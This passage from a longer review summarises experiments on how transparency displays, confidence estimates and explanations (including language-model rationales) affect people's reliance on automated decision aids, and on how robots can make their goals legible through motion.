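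The display improved the students' judgement, but they also became more inclined to agree. Without the better judgement, accepting 91% of the correct advice would have meant rejecting only about 63% of the wrong advice, going by the group averages. With the better judgement and no change in their inclination to agree, they would have accepted about 89% of the correct advice and rejected about 77% of the wrong advice. Overall accuracy would have been almost the same, so which result is better depends on how much more harm comes from accepting bad advice than from rejecting good advice.

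The design of the task may explain some of this. In 10% of the missions where the recommender was right, it had made a mistake too small to change the answer. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft included these missions so that students could not reject the advice whenever they found an error. A student who found the missing rain therefore still had to work out whether it mattered. Mercado and colleagues also gave their participants warnings about uncertain conditions, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which the vehicle task did not provide. Such a warning points to a place where the advice could fail, whereas an operator using the bar graphs has to find it without help.

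Two earlier experiments by members of the same group also found that richer displays made people more inclined to agree, and that the benefit came more from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. *Effect of Automation Transparency in the Management of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) had a worse result. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, increased transparency made people in that study more biased towards the automation, worse at telling good advice from bad, and less likely to reject bad advice.

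### Confidence estimates

The aid can warn the operator more simply by reporting how sure it is. This overlaps with level 3, but a confidence estimate gives only the chance that the advice is right, not how the aid reached it. In the vehicle experiment, 67 of the students also saw on each mission whether the recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and the other 64 did not. The researchers had explained that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones.

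The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, but the students did pay attention to them. When the recommender was highly confident, students accepted 91% of its correct advice and rejected 64% of its wrong advice. When it was not highly confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. The labels therefore changed how willing students were to agree without helping them judge any particular recommendation, and the effects on correct and wrong advice roughly cancelled out. The rich display did not help students use the labels better either, although the researchers had expected low confidence to prompt them to check the bar graphs.

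In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), 56 students steered a simulated ship away from collisions with help from an aid that was right on 24 of the 32 occasions when it recommended a turn. The half who saw the aid's confidence as a percentage followed 75% of its turn recommendations, compared with 72% for the other half, and accepted 61% of its wrong advice, compared with 51%. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure or in trust.

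The students probably learned little from the percentages in that experiment. The aid was right on every easy problem, where it displayed 75% to 80% confidence, and on only 59% of the hard ones, where it displayed 65% to 69%. Its displayed confidence therefore varied by only 15 points, while its accuracy differed by about 40. The students could also see for themselves which problems were hard. They followed the aid on 81% of the easy problems and 64% of the hard ones, averaged over both halves of the group.

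Confidence estimates have worked better elsewhere. In McGuirl and Sarter's *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), pilots received advice from a decision aid about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who also saw continually updated confidence information were less prone to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But the aid's low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so always doing the opposite was a good strategy. Some pilots reported doing this, which meant they also rejected the low-confidence advice that was correct. In the vehicle task, low-confidence advice was right more often than not, so there was no such easy rule.

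A more basic limit is that the system itself produces the confidence estimate, so an aid with no information about the rain has no basis for lowering the estimate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn that people's responsiveness to confidence becomes a problem when the aid has missed something.

### When the extra information is redundant

Some displays fail because they give people reasons they don't need. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, built a task in which the decision develops over time. Participants moved their own ship around a screen with six others and tried to work out which one was hostile. The hostile ship either hunted them by closing in or shadowed them by copying their movements. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the main suspect. Half of the participants also saw the reason, such as that the ship had shadowed theirs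 on 13 of the last 15 moves.

The aid raised participants' accuracy by roughly 25 points to 75%, but it would have scored 87% alone. The stated reason raised trust from 5.0 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers detected no other effect. Participants who saw the reason were no more accurate and took no fewer moves. They accepted 74% of the aid's wrong suggestions, which was not significantly different from the 68% accepted without the reason.

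Participants paused for longer when the text first appeared, so they had not simply ignored it. Patton and colleagues suggest that keeping track of six ships left participants little attention for using the reason, or that the reason wasn't the information they needed. Participants who picked the right ship also named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, with or without the reason, so once the aid had pointed to a ship they could mostly see what the ship was doing. Operators who can already see that it is raining don't need the aid to tell them so, but it is useful for them to know whether the aid has detected the rain.

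Information can also help by correcting a wrong idea about the aid. In the other experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, 72 students learned before they began that the ship aid took the rules of navigation into account. The main rule was to turn right and pass behind the other ship. In an earlier version of the study, students knew this rule but the aid did not use it, and they often rejected its recommendations to turn left. With the new aid and instructions, students followed 61% of its correct left-turn recommendations, up from 48%, and accepted 68% of its wrong advice, down from 85%.

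People moved in the right direction on both good and bad advice, which appears better than anything the confidence estimates achieved. But the researchers compared two separate studies and had changed the algorithm as well as the instructions, so the improvement may have come from more sensible advice. It is also unclear whether the ships ended up any safer, because the paper reports larger passing distances in its first discussion and no difference in its last.

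### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues draw a favourable but qualified conclusion about transparency from their 17 experiments, which they sorted by what the person had to do. When people responded to an agent's proposals, most of the experiments that measured correct acceptances and rejections found more of both. When people supervised an agent and could step in, the results leaned towards better awareness and performance. When people only monitored the agent, the results were unclear, partly because people with nothing to do have little performance to measure.

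A larger meta-analysis of 81 studies by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) was also favourable. Pharmer and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the meta-analysis, report that it found benefits to accuracy, speed and situation awareness. They call the effect on accuracy large in one passage and small to medium in another.

Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, is much more sceptical. This doctoral research identified 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance. To avoid combining dissimilar displays, Rajabiyazdi grouped the experiments by how many kinds of information the researchers had added. One analysis pooled ten experiments that compared a display with the same display plus one more kind of information. *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* concludes that these ten do not support the claim that transparency improves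 performance on average. Rajabiyazdi's own experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts, also found no evidence of benefit from showing them a machine-learning model's reasons.

The reviews differ partly because they measure different things. Van de Merwe and colleagues mostly counted how many results pointed each way. This keeps different tasks separate, but a study with 10 participants can count for as much as one with 176. Rajabiyazdi weighted each experiment by its precision and estimated the average effect across all similar cases, which makes a benefit harder to establish. Failing to establish one does not show that displays are useless, because ten experiments with different tasks and displays may be too few, and the average could hide a real benefit in some of them. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, which would tend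 to make transparency look better than it is, and also notes that many papers left out the statistics needed for pooling.

The reviews also count different things as transparency and as success. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions as transparency. They found that people depended on automation more, which is an improvement only when the automation is reliable enough to justify it. Van de Merwe and colleagues found no experiment in which decisions became less accurate overall, but few of the experiments reported separately how often people accepted good advice and how often they rejected bad advice, which a test of calibration requires.

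### Who benefits, and when

Recent work addresses narrower questions. Much of it comes from psychologists at the University of Western Australia and uses versions of the vehicle task, so the results are easy to compare but may not apply to other tasks.

Some people may be unable to use the extra information. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), participants worked with no, medium or high transparency. Higher transparency made people with good attention control more accurate but did not help people with poorer control. An average across both groups would show a modest benefit that describes neither group. The difference matters for selecting and training operators, and it is a reason not to assume that operators have understood an agent's reasoning just because it was on the screen.

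Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people who chose their own level of detail used the automation no more accurately than people with a fixed level, although greater transparency did improve accuracy. Operators may not know which missions need a closer look. An operator who doesn't suspect rain, for example, has no reason to open the panel that would show it.

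The recommendation itself may be part of the problem. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) separated it from the additional information on the display, either of which could be wrong. With a recommendation, people made faster and more accurate decisions, but they scrutinised the information less closely and were worse at noticing whether it was accurate. On this evidence, withholding the recommendation to keep operators alert would make their decisions less accurate, even if they still had the extra information, because that information significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

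How much a display helps also depends on how reliable people expect the aid to be. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, compared medium- and high-transparency displays for aids of lower and higher reliability. Participants knew which kind of aid they had. With the less reliable aid, the more transparent display helped people accept good advice and reject bad advice. With the more reliable aid, it did not reduce their acceptance of bad advice. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that people who expect an aid to be right may not examine the display closely enough to notice when the aid is wrong. If so, displays protect least against the rare failures of a reliable system, which operators are also least prepared for.

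Improving a display appears to help people more than reminding them to check it carefully. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the system told some participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate. These reminders did not improve the accuracy of their decisions or add to the benefit of a richer display, which helped with or without them.

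### Workload and professional operators

Chen and colleagues expected operators' workload to rise with transparency, since there is more to read, and suggested two ways to limit the increase. The agent can do some of the calculation, such as working out the chance of success, and designers can build the information into symbols already on the screen. For example, a vehicle's icon could grow or fade to show how soon it would arrive and what it could do there.

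Most experiments do not find the predicted increase in workload. Only two of the studies van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed found one. In one study, people looked at the display for longer at a time, and in the other, the extra reading raised their ratings of physical effort. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. In the vehicle experiment, students with the rich display found the work slightly easier and finished one second sooner, probably because the graphs spared them some mental arithmetic. But they may also have saved time by checking less, since they caught no more of the recommender's mistakes.

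Most of these participants were students or members of the public. Only four of the 17 experiments in the review used people with relevant expertise, and two of those four were about ordinary drivers. The richest evidence from professionals is Skraaning and Jamieson's work with licensed operators in a simulated nuclear control room. In two experiments, the displays showed automatic activity beside the affected pump or valve, and the system announced aloud what it was doing. Operators found the task less complex, noticed more disturbances and responded to them faster. Their situation awareness improved only in the experiment where the spoken messages also explained why equipment had failed.

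A third experiment gave the operators an agent that started up the whole plant from cold. Two additional screens listed its current step, past actions and alerts. Workload, awareness and overall performance did not change, but the operators detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew attention away from the plant, and that it was hard to monitor the agent and the process at once. The experiment changed both the type of automation and the type of display, so either could have caused the drop in detections and checks.

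In another of the reviewed studies, airline pilots working from the ground chose diversion airports for aircraft that could not land as planned. They verified the planning aid's proposals less often when the aid was more transparent. This could be complacency or a reasonable saving of effort, depending on whether the proposals were sound, and the number of checks doesn't show which.

A US Army study appears to contradict the finding that displays require little effort. In the November 2025 report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and balance fuel tanks, all at the same time. When software estimated that they were overloaded, it either suggested automating one of the tasks or automated it without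 the pilot's approval. In half of the sessions, a panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. The panel was a small case of two-way transparency because it gave information about the pilot as well as the machine.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and made multitasking less efficient, and they recommend hiding it by default in demanding operations. Their averages do not fit this conclusion well. On a 100-point questionnaire, the pilots rated their workload at about 61 both with and without the panel. The researchers reversed the efficiency score so that a higher number would mean more workload, and the score was lower with the panel, which implies that the pilots multitasked better. With the panel, their average score rose from 0.29 to 0.63 on questions about what would happen next, but fell from 0.78 to 0.70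 on questions about what was going on. Unless the report mislabelled its averages, the panel had mixed effects, and the case for hiding it is weak.

The pilots' trust depended on who decided to automate a task, while the panel had no significant effect on it. Pilots spent less time watching automated tasks when they had agreed to hand them over than when the software had taken them, which Vogl and colleagues interpreted as better-calibrated trust. But a pilot who stops watching an automated task is well calibrated only if the automation is doing that task properly, and the researchers had set it to perform at about 80% to 85% in every session. Less watching therefore shows that the pilots trusted the automation more, but not whether that trust was justified.

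## How explanations affect trust, compared with live displays

People tend to trust a system more once it gives reasons, whether or not the reasons are good. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations raised trust, including in emergencies, and warn that this added trust carries a risk of over-reliance. In most experiments, the explanation appears next to a recommendation that the person can still reject, so they have to use it in the same short time as they would a live display.

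### Four kinds of explanation

The table gives an example of each main kind of explanation for the mission where the vehicle aid fails to account for the rain. The aid's estimates are 18 minutes for the aircraft and 30 for the boat, but the aircraft will actually take 38 because of the rain. The other figures are invented, and the rule trace assumes a version of the aid built from if-then rules.

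| Kind | For the vehicle aid | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | "If one vehicle arrives over 10 minutes sooner and has enough fuel, send it. Aircraft: 12 minutes sooner, enough fuel." | Rules that did not apply, including any rule about rain |
| Feature attribution | Points in favour of the aircraft: arrival time +6, fuel −2, visibility −1 | Anything that was not an input, and whether 18 minutes is right |
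| Counterfactual account | "The boat would have been the choice if the aircraft had needed more than 24 minutes." | Whether the aircraft will need more than 24 minutes |
| Natural-language rationale | "The aircraft can start searching well before the boat, and its extra fuel use is minor on a trip this short." | The figures, and any guarantee that the text matches the calculation |

A rule trace, such as MYCIN's, lists the rules that led to the conclusion. It omits rules that never applied, so an operator will notice that a line about rain is missing only if they already know to expect one.

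Feature attribution divides the credit for a decision among the inputs. If the aid simply adds up weighted scores, the calculation is short:

contribution of an input = weight × (value − reference value)

Here the aircraft earns half a point for each minute by which it beats the boat, and the reference value is a tie, so a 12-minute lead contributes 6 points. A neural network's output is not such a simple sum, so methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate the contributions by varying the inputs and recording how the output changes. Some heatmap methods do the same for images by covering one patch at a time. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) note in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* that different methods often give conflicting accounts of the same decision by the same model.

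A counterfactual account describes what would have changed the decision. It is the most useful of the four on this mission, provided the operator knows that rain delays the aircraft by about 20 minutes. Adding 20 to 18 gives 38, well past the threshold of 24, so the operator should send the boat. A contrastive account, which is closely related, explains why the system chose one option and not another. In *Supporting human-agent communication for explainable planning in spatial-temporal planning problems*, users could question a step in a plan, and the software produced an alternative plan for comparison. Participants found this easier than looking for the cause of a problem by hand, but it only helps people who suspect the right step.

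Natural-language rationales are the easiest explanations to read, but they can also, more easily than other kinds, be written with no connection to the system's decision. This faithfulness problem becomes more serious with language models.

None of the four examples mentions the rain, because the aid has no record of leaving it out. The rich display in the vehicle experiment was better in this respect, because it listed the conditions the recommender had taken into account.

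### How reasons persuade

Lee and See describe three ways people come to trust a machine, and the National Academies apply them to explanations. Affective trust depends on feeling, so an explanation can raise it by making the listener feel safe or respected. Analogic trust depends on a familiar pattern, so a system that talks "like a pilot" may get the trust people give pilots, whatever its explanation contains. Analytic trust comes from following the reasoning to its conclusion, which takes time and which the listener may not be able to do.

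Only the analytic route gives the operator grounds for accepting one recommendation and rejecting the next. Suppose the aid's rationale reads "Light winds, good visibility, aircraft on scene in one-eight minutes". An operator with a background in aviation may trust it because it sounds right, but it would sound just as right if it failed to mention rain. An operator could also doubt a correct recommendation because of how the reasons look on the screen, since the National Academies warn that unfamiliar formats, such as heavily mathematical ones, may lower analogic trust.

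In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) paired 23 experienced trivia players with 16 AI agents in a quiz tournament. The agents offered answers, confidence scores and explanations. Players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but the features that predicted a correct answer were coherent reasoning and a sound understanding of the question.

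### Reasons that carry no information

Eiband and colleagues (2019), one of the studies behind the National Academies' warning, tested whether the form of an explanation can raise trust without any content, using 30 people and a prototype that recommended meals. One group got real explanations, one got none, and one got "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but no substance. The placebic explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. This was a small laboratory study, so it supports only limited conclusions on its own.

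The committee cites Nourani and colleagues (2019) for the same point, but they found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People may accept an empty explanation but react badly to a visibly foolish one.

Mishra and colleagues provide better evidence from a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined two assessments, one based on photographs and one on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the separate assessments, written explanations, or both. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

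Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree made no difference. The table compares the plainest version with the richest. Its last two rows give sensitivity and response bias, calculated from the averages with the earlier formulas.

| | Combined advice only | Separate assessments and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 67.8% | 77.4% |
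| Wrong advice overridden | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Response bias, c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

Participants could barely tell good advice from bad in either version, and the versions differed mainly in how willing participants were to agree. Agreeing more often still helped, because three-quarters of the advice was right. If the AI had been right half the time, the same shift would have helped almost not at all. In many real systems, disagreement between sources does indicate a harder case, so people who ignore it miss a warning.

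### Experiments on over-reliance

Earlier studies of explainable AI reported more favorable results, and Bansal and colleagues identified one reason in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). In most of the studies they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it raised the team's score, though the team still did worse than the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues used AIs that were about as accurate as their participants. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On every task, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations gave no benefit over showing only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong.

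Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people examine AI advice. Their 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some received ordinary explanations, while others had to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so an organisation that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject them. The designs go further than the reminders to check a display, which failed in the vehicle task, because they change what people must do before they can accept the advice.

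Showing people how a model works can also make them worse at noticing its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of simple models that had either two or eight inputs. Some participants saw the model's inputs and their weights, while others saw the model as a black box. People who could see the workings of a two-input model were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also less able to correct it when it made a large error, such as badly overpricing an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

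Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload explained the result. Someone studying the weights on bedrooms and bathrooms may not notice that three bathrooms is odd. Similarly, an operator working out how the aid traded speed against fuel may forget to ask whether 18 minutes is plausible in the rain. The result is a reason for caution about live displays as much as explanations, because the weights were on the screen while people decided.

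Later experiments have had mixed results. In *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (2024), 90 participants solved traffic-route problems with an AI that either gave reasons for its recommendations or did not. Those who got reasons said they were less inclined to hand work over to the system, but they behaved more complacently, which a questionnaire alone would not have shown.

The same paper describes a route-planning experiment by Wright and colleagues (2020) with a different outcome. Participants, who had several tasks to do at once, were least complacent when the agent gave its reasons for changing the route. They were more complacent when it gave no reasons or added details about how recent its information was. The shorter explanation seems to have worked better, but participants in the other work were not multitasking, so the amount of information may not be the only cause of the different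 outcome. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, found similarly mixed effects across 20 papers on explainability. Some reported more trust and reliance, while others reported a higher mental load, slower work or no change in trust.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can produce a fluent reason for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They had 27 people solve visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. Each person answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing either a written rationale or a heatmap.

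| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence, rated 1 to 5 | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

In a second experiment with the same type of puzzle, 100 people worked alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. People with written rationales corrected 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probability it gave to each option. This is limited evidence against fluent explanations, because each group had only 20 people, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), and the rationales and probabilities came from different models. According to the SmarterArticles blog essay *When AI Should Not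 Explain Itself* (2026), the paper was first called "The Persuasion Paradox", and the researchers dropped that framing when they revised it in August 2026.

The third experiment had the opposite result, which justified the researchers' caution. In it, 80 people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

| Support | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
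|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Correcting an answer is harder than rejecting it, since a person can reject the AI's choice and then pick another wrong one. Even so, the group with the language model's explanations accepted more of the good answers and corrected more of the bad ones, and it was the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. Calibrated trust should improve both, and few of the live displays did so. The groups were small here too, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and error correction, which is probably a copying mistake. The gap in accuracy is still probably too large to be due to chance alone.

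Other studies are less encouraging. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a language model's responses improved people's accuracy on LSAT questions by 10%, but when the researchers made the model wrong half the time, people working with it were 4% less accurate than the model alone. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Si and colleagues (2024) in which participants became less accurate when ChatGPT explained a wrong answer.

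Showing how uncertain a model is alongside its reasoning does not reliably help either. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people answers to eight difficult medical questions, and half the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same text, but some also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or each word. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Marking uncertain steps did not increase agreement, but it led people to run fewer web searches and open fewer of the links provided. No version reliably improved accuracy. People seem to have used the uncertainty marks in place of checking, although the marks came from the same model as the answer.

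### When explanations help

Explanations are most likely to help when they make the answer cheaper to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in five experiments, which SmarterArticles summarises, with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI. They argued that people weigh the cost of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all changed how much people over-relied on the AI. In rough terms, a person will check when

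chance that the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice > effort of checking.

An explanation can make a system's advice easier to check. If it draws a route through a maze, for example, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. People look less closely at a reliable aid, perhaps because checking it is less likely to catch an error. If the aid is wrong once in a hundred missions instead of once in four, the expected benefit of the same check is 25 times smaller.

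Ease of checking would account for the difference between Cohen and colleagues' two tasks. If a rationale for an LSAT question points to an unsupported assumption, the reader can check the passage for it. To check a verbal account of a visual pattern, the reader has to translate it back into shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. The models and the explanations also differed between the tasks, so the experiments do not prove that ease of checking was the cause.

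Two other results fit the same account. In Gor and colleagues' tournament, explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped players abandon wrong answers 12% more often. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports a finding by Kim and colleagues that explanations from language models increased reliance, while sources helped people reject wrong answers. With a source, readers can check the answer against something the model did not write. But both explanations and sources made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

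Feedback may help people learn which explanations to believe. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), participants read a short text, answered a question with the help of a virtual agent's explanation and then saw the correct answer. Higher ratings of the agent's explainability correlated with higher trust and better performance, but people who were doing well may have judged the explanations more kindly.

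The task and the user also matter, and spaceflight researchers have begun to test this. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and fuller explanations improved their performance most in those cases. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026), Boyer, Robinson and colleagues went on to compare several types of explanation in a moving simulation. They measured performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference separately, which is sensible because people have often preferred explanations that did not improve their decisions.

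Explanations can be less useful to experienced users. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* found that heatmap explanations lowered mental workload, with a larger effect among less experienced users. Some experienced controllers preferred the black box, perhaps because they were reluctant to change an established routine or needed the explanation less.

### Moving explanations out of the task

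These explanations take time to read, and Christopher Miller, whose dissent the National Academies recorded, thinks that designers often ask for that time at the worst moment. Organisations usually introduce autonomy to let an operator do more with the same attention, but following what the system is doing and why uses up some of the attention saved. An overloaded operator will take in only part of the information at best, and at worst it will distract them from something urgent. Sometimes the information can't reach the operator at all, as in deep space or when an enemy is jamming communications.

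Miller proposes "displaced transparency", which gives people much of the same information at a quieter time. Before a mission, operators can learn in training, planning and briefings what the system will try to do and how it will choose. Afterwards, a debriefing can cover what it did and why. In Miller's example, a reconnaissance vehicle travels for an hour and then searches for an hour. After 45 minutes, a supervisor who helped plan the mission knows without any message that the vehicle is still travelling to the search area, roughly where it is, why it is going and what it will do next.

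Some evidence suggests that explaining decisions after a task suits the way people work. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts found an agent's explanations useful, but mostly in retrospect. They seldom asked for one during the task, mainly because of time pressure, and usually did so only when the agent's decision differed from their own. Miller also cites a meta-analysis of debriefings, covering 46 samples and 2,136 people, in which debriefing improved effectiveness by about 25% on average. That figure is for teams in general, however, and people can question one another in ways that most machines don't allow.

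A plan shows the supervisor what should be happening, not what is happening. Miller accepts this limitation but replies that a shared plan makes live messages shorter, because the vehicle has to report only its current status or a departure from the plan. This works if the vehicle can recognise the departure. On the rain mission, the aid detects nothing abnormal, so the operator will discover the problem only when 18 minutes have passed and the aircraft has not arrived. The plan helps the operator notice the delay, but a live display of the conditions taken into account could have prevented it.

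A briefing might still make that display quicker to use. Operators could learn beforehand to compare the list of conditions with the weather symbols on the map, and to ignore the rest of the screen unless the two differ. Explaining why this matters would then take no time during the mission. But if the aid leaves out rain only sometimes, operators can't learn from a briefing which missions will be affected.

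Systems that learn create a further problem, because what operators learned in a briefing may no longer be true. If developers release updates at known times, they can brief operators on each one, much as airlines notify pilots of changes to procedures. They can't do this for a system that keeps learning while it works, or for changes they haven't noticed. Endsley and others conclude that such systems need more live transparency. This is reasonable, but an overloaded operator still has no extra time to read. Displaying a few facts that are likely to have changed is therefore easier to justify than adding full explanations.

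Most experiments on live displays found no increase in workload, which seems at first to count against Miller's argument. Miller responds that researchers have rarely tested people during real overload, and have relied on coarse self-ratings when they measured workload. The Army aviators were tested in conditions closer to overload, and their results with the extra panel were mixed. A fair test would give the same information to different operators before, during or after a busy mission, and include some missions on which the system departs from its plan.

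### Displays and explanations compared

Few experiments have directly compared live displays with explanations, so this section compares results from studies with different tasks and participants. It separates explanations given with the advice from those people study afterwards, because only the first kind can change the decision being made.

| | Live display | Explanation with the advice | Explanation in a debriefing |
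|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Throughout the task | Before the person accepts or rejects the advice | After the outcome, in time for the next mission |
| Content | Current state, inputs, reasoning and forecasts | Reasons for one recommendation | Reasons, together with what actually happened |
| Ease of checking | Good if the person can compare it with the outside world | Good for a cited clue or source, poor for a fluent summary | Best, because the person has time and often knows the right answer |
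| Effect on reliance | More good advice accepted, with uneven gains in rejecting bad advice | Often more acceptance of good and bad advice alike, with exceptions where checking is easy | Few direct tests with AI systems |

For the vehicle aid, a designer could divide the material between the live screen and the debriefing. The 25-second screen would list the weather conditions that the aid counted and show that the boat becomes the better choice if the aircraft needs more than 24 minutes. The operator could check both against the map. The designer would save the full explanation of how the aid trades speed against fuel for the debriefing, along with the missions on which the aid sent the wrong vehicle.

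## Showing intent to human and machine teammates through actions and messages

The walker on the beach can't use the operator's screen or the debriefing, and can judge the aircraft only by watching it. People who work beside a robot are often in a similar position, because they have to watch their work rather than a display. Roboticists have therefore studied how a robot can reveal its goal through its movements.

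### Inferring a goal from movement

Suppose the aircraft is flying to one of two neighbouring coves, north or south, and a searcher on foot wants to cover the other. The searcher watches the start of the flight and considers which cove would better account for it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model this inference with Bayes' rule:

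P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the probability the observer assigned to each goal before the aircraft moved. P(path so far | goal) is how likely the observer thinks this path would be if the aircraft had that goal. ∝ means the results still need scaling so they add up to 100%.

The following numbers are invented. Both coves are equally likely at first. If the aircraft flies out midway between them, the searcher thinks this path has a probability of 0.2 under either goal, and so stays at 50%. If the aircraft swings wide to the north instead, the searcher might give that path a probability of 0.3 for the north cove and 0.1 for the south:

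P(north | bent path) = (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.75

The bend raises the searcher's confidence to 75%, but the aircraft flies further and arrives later. A message can sometimes raise confidence as much with less delay. If a radio message had already made the north cove 80% likely, the midway path would leave that figure unchanged, and the bent path would raise it to 92%.

A robot that plans its movements this way needs an estimate of how likely each path seems to the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that people expect efficient movement, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost, such as its length, goes up. With some approximation, the rule becomes:

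P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−detour) × P(goal)

The detour is the length of the path so far, plus the shortest route from there to the goal, minus the shortest route from the start to the goal. Swinging north is a small detour if the goal is the north cove and a large one if it is the south cove, so it helps the searcher tell which cove is the goal.

### Predictable, legible and explicable action

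In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) showed that predictability and legibility, which people tend to equate, can conflict. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. A direct flight to the north cove is predictable, but if another cove is close by, it isn't legible until late in the flight.

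To plan a legible path, the software scores each candidate by the probability that an observer would assign to the true goal at each moment, with more weight on the early moments. It starts from the most predictable path and adjusts it step by step to raise the score. This calculation produces the exaggerated bend without anyone having to program it. With three goals in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is direct, since a bend either way would suggest one of the others.

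Researchers who study how to plan whole tasks, and not just movements, use a third term, explicability. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, define it as how close a plan comes to what the observer would expect, given a known goal. This is almost what Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa call predictability. Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictable" more narrowly, for a plan whose remaining steps the observer can work out.

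| Property | Does the observer know the goal? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | Yes | The aircraft takes the direct route that the observer expected |
| Predictable, in the narrower sense | Yes | The aircraft has passed a headland, and only one sensible route remains |
| Legible | No | The aircraft swings north early, so the observer can rule out the south cove |

A plan can be explicable without being predictable in the narrower sense, for instance when two routes are equally short and the observer can't tell which one the aircraft will take. The reverse happens when a strange first move leaves only one way to continue.

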